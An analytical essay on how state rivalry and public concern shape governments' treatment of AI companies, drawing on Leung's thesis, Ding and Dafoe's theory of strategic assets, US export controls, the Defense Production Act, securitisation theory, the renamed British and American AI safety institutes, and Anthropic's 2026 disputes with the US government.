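# AI as a strategic and security technology: how state interests and public concern shape what companies do

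## The companies, the governments and the powers at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, translating documents or interpreting images. A small number of companies build the most capable systems and sell them to the public, other businesses and governments. Armies can use the same systems to plan, and criminals can use them to break into networks, so governments treat AI as a security matter as well as a product. One argument in international relations is that rivalry between countries and public worry about harm predictably lead governments to restrict AI companies and to draw them into defence and security work. The fullest statement of this argument is Leung's (2019) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which compared AI with earlier American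 technologies.

### The models, their makers and the money

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, a law review article by a US Marine Corps lawyer (Massey, 2025), uses the term foundation model for a system that learns from broad, unlabelled data and can then do many general tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That definition is hard to use in legislation because it shifts as the technology advances, and in 2025 California's legislature set a fixed threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.

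The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published many of theirs.

The main American builders of frontier models are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the developer xAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic as the leader in June, largely because it focused early on business customers. It warned that the lead might not last, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for expansion.

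AI companies get their money mainly from private customers and investors. Anthropic's biggest customers are companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In late November the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's revenue at about $81 billion a year at its current rate, and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Drawing on Anthropic's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised before the shares went on sale and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power (Parekh's figure is $895 billion). The share sale and a private placement then raised about $119.5 billion, at an implied valuation of some $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions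 in compute*, pointed out that the computing bills are fixed while the customers can leave at any time. Government actions that frighten customers therefore matter more than the size of the government's own contracts would suggest.

Control of Anthropic is also private. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees chooses a majority of the board. The company's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

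### Why the state buys and does not build

During much of the Cold War, government laboratories and defence-funded research groups did much of the frontier work in strategic technologies. Leung describes how private capital later came to fund the leading research groups, most of them inside companies that sell worldwide, while the remaining public funding came at arm's length. A state that wants the best technology for its armed forces therefore has to get it from these companies, which put commercial incentives ahead of national interests.

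The sums involved make it hard to go back. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion since fiscal year 2020 for all activities under the Defense Production Act, a law for building up defence industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is about a ninth of what Anthropic raised in its share sale and placement. A government could in principle spend far more, but it would still have to recruit the researchers.

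A state that buys AI from companies can still choose among them. In June 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. Fortune (2026) reported that the department would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". The department could change suppliers within months, but it moved to other companies' models rather than to one of its own.

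Two terms help explain why the state cares who supplies it. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or can be used for both benefit and harm. A general purpose technology has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it; economists' usual examples are the steam engine and electricity. A dual-use technology need not be general purpose, since a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, has few other applications. Leung uses the term "strategic general purpose technology" for a general purpose technology that also bears substantially on national security, and she counts AI as one. Such technologies are difficult for governments to restrict because a restriction aimed at military use also affects a great many ordinary customers.

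### What a US government can do

**Export controls** are legal limits on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The United States runs two main systems. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items. Its rules are stricter, and nearly every export needs approval. An item's listing can therefore determine whether it has an international market.

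The Entity List restricts exports to specific foreign companies, institutions and individuals that the US government considers a security or foreign policy risk. Suppliers need a licence to send them American items that might not otherwise require one, and the Commerce Department often starts with a presumption of refusal. The rules also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

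If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a foreign national, US law treats that as an export to the engineer's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. This is called a deemed export, and a conversation can be enough to count as one. Permanent residents are exempt. Because AI developers hire from all over the world, this rule could affect their internal work more than any other part of export law.

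These controls have a large gap. With some exceptions, the commercial export rules do not cover software that its maker has published. Massey makes a related point about investment controls, which apply to transactions and so do not reach someone who downloads open-source software for free. On his account, the US government has had some success in regulating AI hardware and data, but much less with algorithms and software.

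**Screening of foreign investment** limits who may buy into a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can demand conditions, and the President can block or undo a deal. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended the committee's remit beyond takeovers to some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology or sensitive personal data. This affects developers that raise money on the scale above, since state funds from the Gulf have bought into several of them. A related law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the President block or regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Biden used it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

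**Purchasing** is the power a government has as a customer to write conditions into its contracts or stop buying. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to permit all lawful government uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security and can be barred from defence work. Nolan (2026) describes the court rulings that followed in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked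 the full court to rehear the case, so the extent of this power is unsettled. The company has also warned investors that the government's actions may lead private customers to delay purchases, forgo them or ask for extra contractual protection.

**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the President direct domestic industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes its main parts. Title I lets the President require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it ahead of other orders. He must first find that the material is scarce and critical to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title III provides incentives through loans, subsidies and promises to purchase. Title VII includes authority for voluntary agreements with industry.

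Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine-related contracts. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the government was spending money under the Act on energy projects, including a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Act to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is less clear whether Title I could force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects. The scarcity condition fits vaccines or steel better than software, which a company can copy at will, although the computing power needed to run a model is scarce.

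Most of the Defense Production Act is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap funding law, moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The President signed that law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A bill that passed its House committee by 41 votes to 0 would renew the Act for five years but confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The Act's investment screening provisions do not expire with the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

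**Ordinary regulation** covers the remaining federal and state statutes and agency rules, on matters such as product safety, privacy and competition. It can apply without a foreign buyer or an emergency, but it requires a legislature to pass a law or an agency to have authority under an existing one, and companies can lobby and sue at each stage. Export controls are quicker to impose because Congress has given the executive broad authority over them and exempted most decisions from the public comment and court review that slow other rules. A government that wants to act quickly on AI therefore has a practical reason to call the problem a security issue, whether or not it is one.

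### Two distinctions

A government may want to restrict a company, or it may want the company to work for it. The argument about rivalry and public concern predicts both, but each needs its own evidence, because a ministry can buy heavily from an industry it hardly regulates or buy nothing from one it regulates strictly. Sometimes a government uses a restriction to pressure a company into cooperating, and the Anthropic dispute looks like an example. The department wanted the models on wider terms, and when Anthropic refused, the department excluded the company.

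Restrictions also differ in what they restrict. Transfer rules limit who abroad may obtain a technology. An example is the export controls that, according to Semafor, the US government put on one of Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. Conduct rules limit how a company builds or uses the technology at home. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The two kinds can overlap. Semafor described the controlled model as off the market altogether in the days that followed, and the White House was worried that users could get round its safeguards, which is a concern about how the company had built it.

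Rivalry between states affects the two kinds of rule differently. A competing state has an obvious interest in keeping a technology from its rival. A rule that slows the state's own companies may seem to help the rival, even if the public would welcome it. A simple count of new AI rules would mix the two kinds and could mislead in either direction.

### The question in 2019

In 2019 many commentators doubted that governments had much power over the large technology companies. Leung reviews the long academic history of this doubt. Raymond Vernon wrote in 1971 of sovereignty "at bay" before the multinational corporation, and Susan Strange later described states as becoming "merely the handmaidens of firms". Scholars most often explained this weakness as the result of a race to the bottom. A company that can operate anywhere will favour places with light rules, so states that want its investment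 keep their rules light. Other scholars replied that the state's role had changed but not shrunk, and the dispute was still unresolved when AI became its newest example.

The companies' own staff seemed to be a second obstacle. Skilled researchers were scarce, and a company that angered them could lose people it could not replace. Google had decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested, which made it seem that engineers could veto military work.

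By then, more than two dozen governments had published national AI strategies, and China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leung cites one count in which US defence investment in AI rose from $16 million to $93.1 million, which was fast growth but still a small sum for a large technology company. Leung nevertheless predicted that the state would increasingly restrict the companies, with export controls as a principal tool, and that the researchers' influence would decline. If the common view was right, companies worth more than a trillion dollars should by now be largely setting their own terms, and a defence ministry should struggle to find a supplier whose engineers would allow the sale.

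## What makes a technology strategic, and what a security label does

Leung's prediction applies only to technologies that count as strategic, and governments rarely explain how they decide which ones do. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's report on Chinese trade practices mentioned "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for ten "strategic industries", 116 times. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) complain that people have argued for decades over what "strategic" means without settling it, although the label brings money and high-level attention. They propose their own test.

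### Externalities between rivals

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. On Ding and Dafoe's account, an asset is strategic when it has externalities that are large and that favour one country over its rivals. Companies and military services will then handle the asset badly if the state leaves them to it, because they do not bear the full national cost or collect the full national gain. The test takes the form of a product:

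strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Externality is the part of its costs and benefits that separate companies or services have no reason to consider. Nationalisation is the extent to which the effects fall on one nation and not on its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry units cannot do without the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it needs no special attention from the state. ITER, a 35-nation fusion energy project, is important and very hard to replicate, but its results will go to many countries at once. Officials can use the formula as a reminder to check the three factors separately, but they cannot calculate a strategic level from it, because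 Ding and Dafoe supply no units and admit that the cut-offs are unclear.

They then describe three ways in which such externalities arise.

The **cumulative** logic applies where early leaders keep their lead because entry is so costly. The main example is aircraft engines, which are expensive to develop and where experience matters a lot. Chinese defence firms still trail the top producers despite government support. Much of the knowledge needed to build stealth fighters is held collectively within organisations rather than written down, so a rival could not acquire it even by kidnapping engineers.

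The **infrastructure** logic applies where a technology's benefits spread so widely that no single investor can collect them. American railways between 1850 and 1890 let workers move, factories grow and wholesalers ship food across the country. Military services can also miss such benefits. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share the work with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up. Britain had less advanced radar but had built a whole air defence system around it.

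The **dependency** logic applies where a country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy could cut off and has few substitutes. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's supply. The British blockade then stopped the shipments. A private importer has too little reason to prepare for a cut-off, because most of the damage would fall on others.

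An asset can gain or lose strategic status over time. Steel lost much of its strategic status as production methods became standard and spread. The logics can also conflict. When Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against dependence on distant oilfields instead of British mines.

Ding and Dafoe's theory is about what leaders should treat as strategic, whereas Leung predicts what leaders will do. A government may restrict something that fails Ding and Dafoe's test, or neglect something that passes it.

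### AI chips as a worked example

Chips score highly on all three factors. They are important because most modern industry, military aircraft and radar run on them, and AI developers need them in enormous quantities. The cumulative logic applies because few firms can afford the factories or have the experience to keep up. The infrastructure logic applies because better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots. The dependency logic is the most obvious of the three, because a small group of factories makes the advanced chips that armed forces and technology companies need. These effects also divide rivals, because a country that hosts a key supplier can refuse to sell to another.

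A high score does not determine which policy a state should choose, however. Ding and Dafoe discuss chipmaking machines, a market in which American firms had about a half share worldwide. The dependency logic favours withholding the machines from China. The cumulative logic favours selling as many as possible, because revenue helps a firm stay ahead and because European and Japanese competitors could make the sales that American firms gave up. A state could therefore respond to a strategic technology with restrictions, subsidies or help with exports. Predicting restrictions in particular, as Leung does, requires a further reason to expect them.

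In 2021, Ding and Dafoe thought that the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI as a whole and that policymakers were paying too much attention to dependency. They also doubted that an army could keep a lead for long in uses built on open research, such as image recognition. Open-weight models strengthen this doubt. If a rival can download a model, the benefits no longer go mainly to the country that built it, and the model's strategic level drops however capable it is.

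### Leung's ratings

Leung needed a definition for choosing historical cases that resemble AI, and she applied three tests. The first is economic value that the developers themselves can capture, since otherwise companies would have little reason to build the technology. The second is security relevance, which a technology has if it transforms what an army can do or poses a risk of serious harm through misuse, accidents or slower effects such as weaker strategic stability. The third is generality, meaning use across many parts of the economy.

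Leung's economic test differs from Ding and Dafoe's. Hers excludes transport infrastructure, for example, because the benefits go to the whole economy rather than to the developers. Ding and Dafoe use railways as a leading example of a strategic asset for that same reason. Leung's test requires the profits to stay with the developer because she is interested in technologies that produce powerful companies, with which the state must then bargain.

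She rated seven candidates:

| Technology | Economic value | Security relevance | Generality | Case study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | High | High | High | Yes |
| Biotechnology | High | High | High | Yes |
| Aerospace | High | High | Moderate | Yes |
| Nuclear technology | High | High | Low | No |
| Microprocessors | High | Low | High | No |
| Lasers | Moderate | Low | Moderate | No |
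| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Unclear | High | No |

She chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography because they ranked highest overall. She excluded nuclear technology because its uses are too narrow, and microprocessors because they rated low for security.

Leung's microprocessor rating looks poor in hindsight, since chips later became the main object of AI export controls. It was already doubtful in 2019. Leung herself cites the use of information technology in military command systems as a clear case of military value, and those systems run on microprocessors. A month after submitting the thesis, she and two colleagues published an article on export controls, which Ding and Dafoe cite on chipmaking equipment. Ding and Dafoe's own table lists integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onwards, both economically and militarily.

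One likely explanation is that her security test considers what a technology can do but not who can be denied it. Processors rarely harm anyone directly, but they became a security matter because frontier AI needs them, China wanted them and a few suppliers could refuse to sell them. The rivalry with China and the suppliers' hold on the market can both change while the processors stay the same, so such ratings are best read as judgements about a particular period.

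The three chosen cases also score high on nearly every property, so they cannot show which property drives government behaviour. Including nuclear technology would have helped, because it has high security relevance but few uses. If governments controlled it at least as tightly as the others, that would suggest that security matters much more than generality. The ratings may also be circular, since an analyst may rate cryptography high on security partly because the US government is known to have fought over it. These problems weaken the claim that Leung's cases show a pattern for a whole class of technologies, though they do not refute her forecast for AI.

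### Securitisation

In practice, a technology becomes a security matter when someone persuades others to treat it as one. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of this process, called securitisation, in a 1998 book. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises its elements. A speaker with some authority presents a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the nation, and calls for urgent measures outside ordinary politics. An audience then accepts or rejects the call.

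A 2024 proposal has most of these elements. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended speeding up work on artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission was the speaker and Congress was the audience. The threat was that China might get there first, and the exceptional measure was a crash programme under state direction. Scholars call a recommendation like this a securitising move, meaning an attempt at securitisation. It succeeds when the audience accepts that the danger justifies the measure.

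Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American statements on AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press, and found two ways of talking about security. Some speakers name an adversary and demand urgent action, while others describe risks that regulators should manage over time. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI referred to China 696 times. Militarisation made up 10.7% of the themes the researchers coded in that report, compared with 1.6% in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, while regulation made up 3.3% of the themes in the report and 20.3% in the order. But a security commission would not be expected to write like a regulator, and these counts cannot show whether the statements persuaded their audiences.

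The boundary between security and ordinary politics is also less clear than the theory suggests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard the Biden order's reporting duties as ordinary because drug and aircraft makers face similar ones, yet Biden imposed them under the Defense Production Act, a security power. Conversely, an official can take an exceptional step with very little persuasion if a legislature has already granted the power to do so. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary imposed export controls on Anthropic through a letter ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the letter as a clear case of securitisation, in which a few officials decide who may use a model and on what terms. But the Commerce Department already had broad authority over exports, so the Secretary did not need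 to win over a new audience.

### Real threats and persuasive ones

According to the theory, successful securitisation shows only that people were persuaded to see something as a threat. The threat may be real, exaggerated or absent. Ding and Dafoe's main case study, American worries about Japan in the 1980s, includes both overstated and understated threats.

In 1986 the US government designated the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe find that security concerns drove the decision more than lobbying did, since the American firms were too scattered to organise well. Part of the threat was real, because Japan dominated some specialised tools, such as grinders for ceramics. But the limits also covered standard tools that many countries made, and they worked against the policy's purpose by holding back new suppliers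 in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing the dependence on Japan.

The opposite error came to light in November 1988, when Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, announced that it was closing. The stock of fibre would have run out before anyone could approve a replacement. The government and the aerospace industry kept the company open, but until then nobody in the Defense Department had treated rayon as a security problem. Ding and Dafoe present these cases as illustrations and accept that they do not prove better labels would have made the country stronger.

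An argument about strategic technologies needs a measure of their danger that does not depend on official language. Defining them as whatever governments call strategic would make the argument true by definition.

The effects of a security label depend largely on the measure that comes with it, and even a label inspired by rivalry can do good. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule requiring AI companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft, which would also keep the weights from criminals. But they warn that the same rivalry could push states to develop AI less cautiously and make agreements harder to reach.

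### The renamed safety institutes

In 2025, Britain and the United States each renamed a government body for testing AI, dropping the word "safety". These cases are useful because each body's work can be compared before and after the change of name.

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But under the same announcement, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek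 contrasted this with the institute's aim at its launch in 2023 to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military use of frontier AI. That goes further than the announcement, which described the partnership as a way to assess risks. Kyle (2025) listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse when explaining the name to a parliamentary committee. But a ministerial statement from the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, also mentioned possible harm from "the models themselves", without any malicious user. The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and testing ways to reduce them. The British work seems to cover fewer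 social harms and more crime than before, while its core has stayed much the same. Leung has a stake in this, since she works at the institute and became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American change began in June 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In effect, he accused his predecessors of invoking a threat to justify rules they wanted anyway. His own plan still relied on national security, since the centre would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.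 It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

Opinions differed on how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement from an advocacy group that welcomed the continuation of the core mission under a new name. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Testing for dangerous capabilities remained, while the work on foreign rivals and foreign regulation fits Carvao's description.

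Larger changes came in 2026, when Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a report that officials had told the centre to pause publication of its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some technical work continued, and in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI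 partnership* (2026).

Neither renaming in 2025 was a full case of securitisation, because neither came with an exceptional measure. The pause in publication is closer to one, since a threat can be used to justify secrecy. But the reported reason for the pause was administrative, and a similar label in Britain did not lead to one. The American centre's loss of leadership and independence probably mattered more than its name.

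### Oil or nuclear weapons

Comparing AI to older technologies can steer policy much as a security label does. Two of the most common comparisons are with oil and nuclear weapons.

Ding and Dafoe call oil the prototype of a strategic asset because all three logics apply to it strongly. A few large companies dominate the market, whole economies run on it, and an enemy can cut it off. In 1941 Japan relied on the United States for 80% of its oil, and the American embargo severely damaged its armed forces. Someone who sees AI as similar will want several suppliers, secure trade routes, reserves, and rules for a market in which private companies stay in charge. Supporters of this comparison also propose international oversight of trade in the raw materials for chips. The same set of policies includes an embargo if a country controls the supply.

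Comparing AI to nuclear weapons suggests much tighter state control, but the comparison supports two different programmes. Some people want their government to build the most powerful AI first and take the Manhattan Project as their model, while others look to arms control because they think nobody should build it without strict limits. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which many leading researchers signed, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

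The main reason to doubt the nuclear comparison, shown in Leung's table, is that nuclear technology has few uses and AI has many. Ding and Dafoe add that their own formula may give nuclear weapons a low score, despite the weapons' importance, because states already manage them directly. Private companies, by contrast, build and sell most AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Ding and Dafoe quote, thinks AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. On that view, a government should mainly help its industries and armed forces adopt the technology.

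Oil is the better comparison for chips and for access to models over the internet, since a supplier can withhold both. RUSI argues that American allies learned from the June 2026 order that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and expects other countries to turn towards their own models or open-weight ones as a result. Oil importers react similarly to an embargo. The comparison fails for model weights, because anyone who holds a copy can make another. A stolen model is more like a leaked nuclear weapon design, except that the weapon also requires uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain in the right form, while the model will run on hardware that many companies already own. A government that wanted to stop the spread of AI as it tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would therefore also have to control chips, which have far more civilian users than enriched uranium does.

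## The argument step by step

Ding and Dafoe's formula helps to identify strategic technologies, but it doesn't explain what governments and companies then do about them. Leung built a simplified model of how three groups behave while a technology matures. She took the method from strategic choice, an approach in international relations that explains events by what each actor wants and by the options and information available to it. She treats the wants as fixed, so in her model relations between a government and an industry change because of shifts in who has the money, skill and legal power, or in what the public thinks.

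### Three actors and four resources

In this model, the state is a country's national government. It wants economic growth and military strength from the technology, and protection against misuse, accidents and slower harms. Companies want profit. They care about military uses only as a market, but they also try to shape the laws and trade rules they work under, so Leung describes them as political actors with economic motives. She defines researchers as people at universities and non-profit institutions. They want to pursue research, for some mixture of prestige, money and curiosity, and they generally expect to do so openly. Her definition of researchers doesn't fit well with her later forecasts about AI researchers, which mostly concern company employees.

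Four things determine how far each actor gets its way. Each can be a resource for the actor or a constraint on it. The table also shows which way Leung expects each to change as the technology matures.

| | State | Companies | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource, declining | Resource, growing | Constraint, steady |
| Capacity to innovate | Resource, declining | Resource, growing | Resource, declining |
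| Legislation | Resource, growing | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing |
| Public concern | Constraint, growing | Constraint, growing | Resource, steady |

Researchers always need somebody else's money, and it comes with conditions that constrain them. A government grant may carry legal restrictions, while a company may want less basic research and fewer open publications. Public concern reaches governments through voters, and companies through customers and staff. Researchers can gain influence by voicing this concern, since they have some claim to be working for the common good.

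### Three phases

Leung divides a technology's life into three phases. In the first, *emergence and promise*, a series of scientific discoveries opens a new field. Nobody knows yet whether it will produce anything saleable, so most private investors stay away. The government pays for the research, and universities and public laboratories carry it out.

*Commercialisation and proliferation* begins when private money arrives. Researchers file more patents, start-ups appear, and supply chains spread across borders. Armed forces take more interest, often after somebody has used the technology successfully in combat. Other countries build up their own industries, so the leading country (the United States in all her cases) loses ground to them. People also begin to worry about malicious use.

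In the *consolidation and contestation* phase, a few companies come to dominate, partly through mergers, and their disputes with the state get worse. She expects this phase to usually start with a sudden event, such as a well-publicised failure or misuse, that frightens the public and so gives the government the momentum to regulate.

Leung dated AI's first phase from 1956, the year of a founding summer workshop at Dartmouth College, to 2012. She dated its commercial phase from 2013 onwards, so the contested phase still lay ahead when she wrote. She already counted seven companies whose AI capabilities far exceeded everyone else's: Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Baidu. The industry is concentrated, as she expected, but of the four main American builders of frontier models in 2026, only Google was on her list.

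The shift from government to private funding is the best documented part of the model. The US government, mainly through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, paid for much of the early work on AI. Between 2009 and 2014, private investors put in more than $17 billion. Leung also compares the 2017 research budgets of Amazon ($16.1 billion) and Alphabet ($13.9 billion) with $5.3 billion of federal spending on autonomous and unmanned systems. This comparison is loose because the company figures cover all their research. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) makes a closer comparison, in which the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI and Google spent that much on its laboratory DeepMind alone. Researchers moved too, with about 70% of new AI PhDs now going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier.

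The state keeps the power to legislate, and Leung expects that power to become more useful as the industry matures. Early on there is little to legislate about, but later there are identifiable products and companies to write rules for. This is open to dispute. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites David Collingridge's argument, made about half a century ago, that control is easiest at the start, when nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. In the usual statement of his dilemma, control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are plain. Both views can be right, since a government may find it easier to say what it wants to forbid and harder to forbid it. But Leung's model does not include the rising cost of control, which might make a state hesitate before it regulates a very large industry.

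Leung derives seven relationships from these changes, three synergies and four conflicts. She calls a relationship a synergy when two actors' goals agree and their resources complement each other, and a conflict when their goals clash and at least one can hinder the other. The state supports researchers, though this matters less over time. Companies increasingly support researchers too, and the state increasingly needs what companies make. All four conflicts grow. The state tries to stop companies from spreading the technology abroad and researchers from spreading knowledge and skills. The public increasingly opposes companies that sell to the state for military use, and researchers clash with companies over ethics.

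The state and companies conflict directly on only one item on this list, the spread of the technology, which is mainly a matter for transfer rules. The model covers domestic conduct rules only through the general expectation that a shocking event will lead to regulation. It is therefore much more specific about export controls than about domestic safety law.

### The premises and what would count against them

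Leung presents all this as a history in phases. As an argument, it runs:

1. The state wants economic growth, military strength and safety from the technology.
2. As the technology matures, the state comes to depend on companies for it.
3. Rivalry with other states raises the value of having the technology and the cost of letting it leak.
4. Public concern grows, often after a failure or misuse.
5. The state keeps the power to make laws that companies have to obey.
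6. The state therefore restricts the companies and presses them to serve defence.

Few people would dispute that states have these three goals, but the goals conflict, and Leung doesn't say how much weight each one gets. An export control, for example, may improve safety but hurt growth by reducing sales. She expects security to take priority as competition with China intensifies, and much of the argument depends on that expectation. If a government kept giving up controls to protect exports, that would be evidence against it. The order in which the goals arise may also matter. She calls AI a civilian-first technology because it began as an academic project and the US government at first valued it mainly for growth. Military leadership became a central aim only in 2014, with a Pentagon plan called the Third Offset Strategy, and the risks became a focus later still.

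The claim about dependence would fail if government laboratories kept pace with the leading companies. A state can also depend on an industry without depending on any one company in it, as the Department of War's move away from Anthropic showed. An irreplaceable company could use the state's dependence to demand lenient treatment, and the premise would then count against restriction. The state can make stricter demands when several suppliers compete.

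The effect of rivalry on government controls is hard to test because other things usually change at the same time. Rivalry would look less important if a government loosened its controls while a rival was catching up, or imposed equally strict ones without a rival. Leung's cases offer some evidence of the second kind. She names China as the threat behind the satellite controls, but bioterrorism as the threat for biotechnology, and cyberattacks and foreign espionage for cryptography. Her history supports the broad claim that governments restrict technologies when they feel threatened more than the narrower claim that they do so because of rivalry between states.

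The argument requires public concern to rise and to change what governments do. Opinion polls can measure whether concern has risen. Its effect on governments is harder to establish, but rules adopted without public pressure would count as evidence against it, as would strong concern that led to no rules. Leung found her cases inconclusive on this point. Her tables track the effect of public concern on three actors in three cases, and the effect matched her expectations in only four of the nine instances. For AI, she pointed to a run of bad publicity in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and IBM's Watson system reportedly recommended unsafe cancer treatments.

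The power to legislate would matter little if companies could escape by moving abroad, defeat the rules in court or keep legislatures from passing them. In 2019, Leung's evidence that the law was about to tighten was mainly that Congress was paying more attention to AI. Congress had hardly discussed AI before 2016, and in 2017 and 2018 its members introduced six AI-related bills, two of them about autonomous vehicles. Bills have no legal force until they pass, so these were weak evidence for her view, and the 2018 law on foreign investment was better evidence.

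Even if all five premises hold, the state could help its companies instead of restricting them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to remove any barrier to national power. According to the paper, this is particularly clear in the United States and China, where several official policies put AI innovation ahead of governance.

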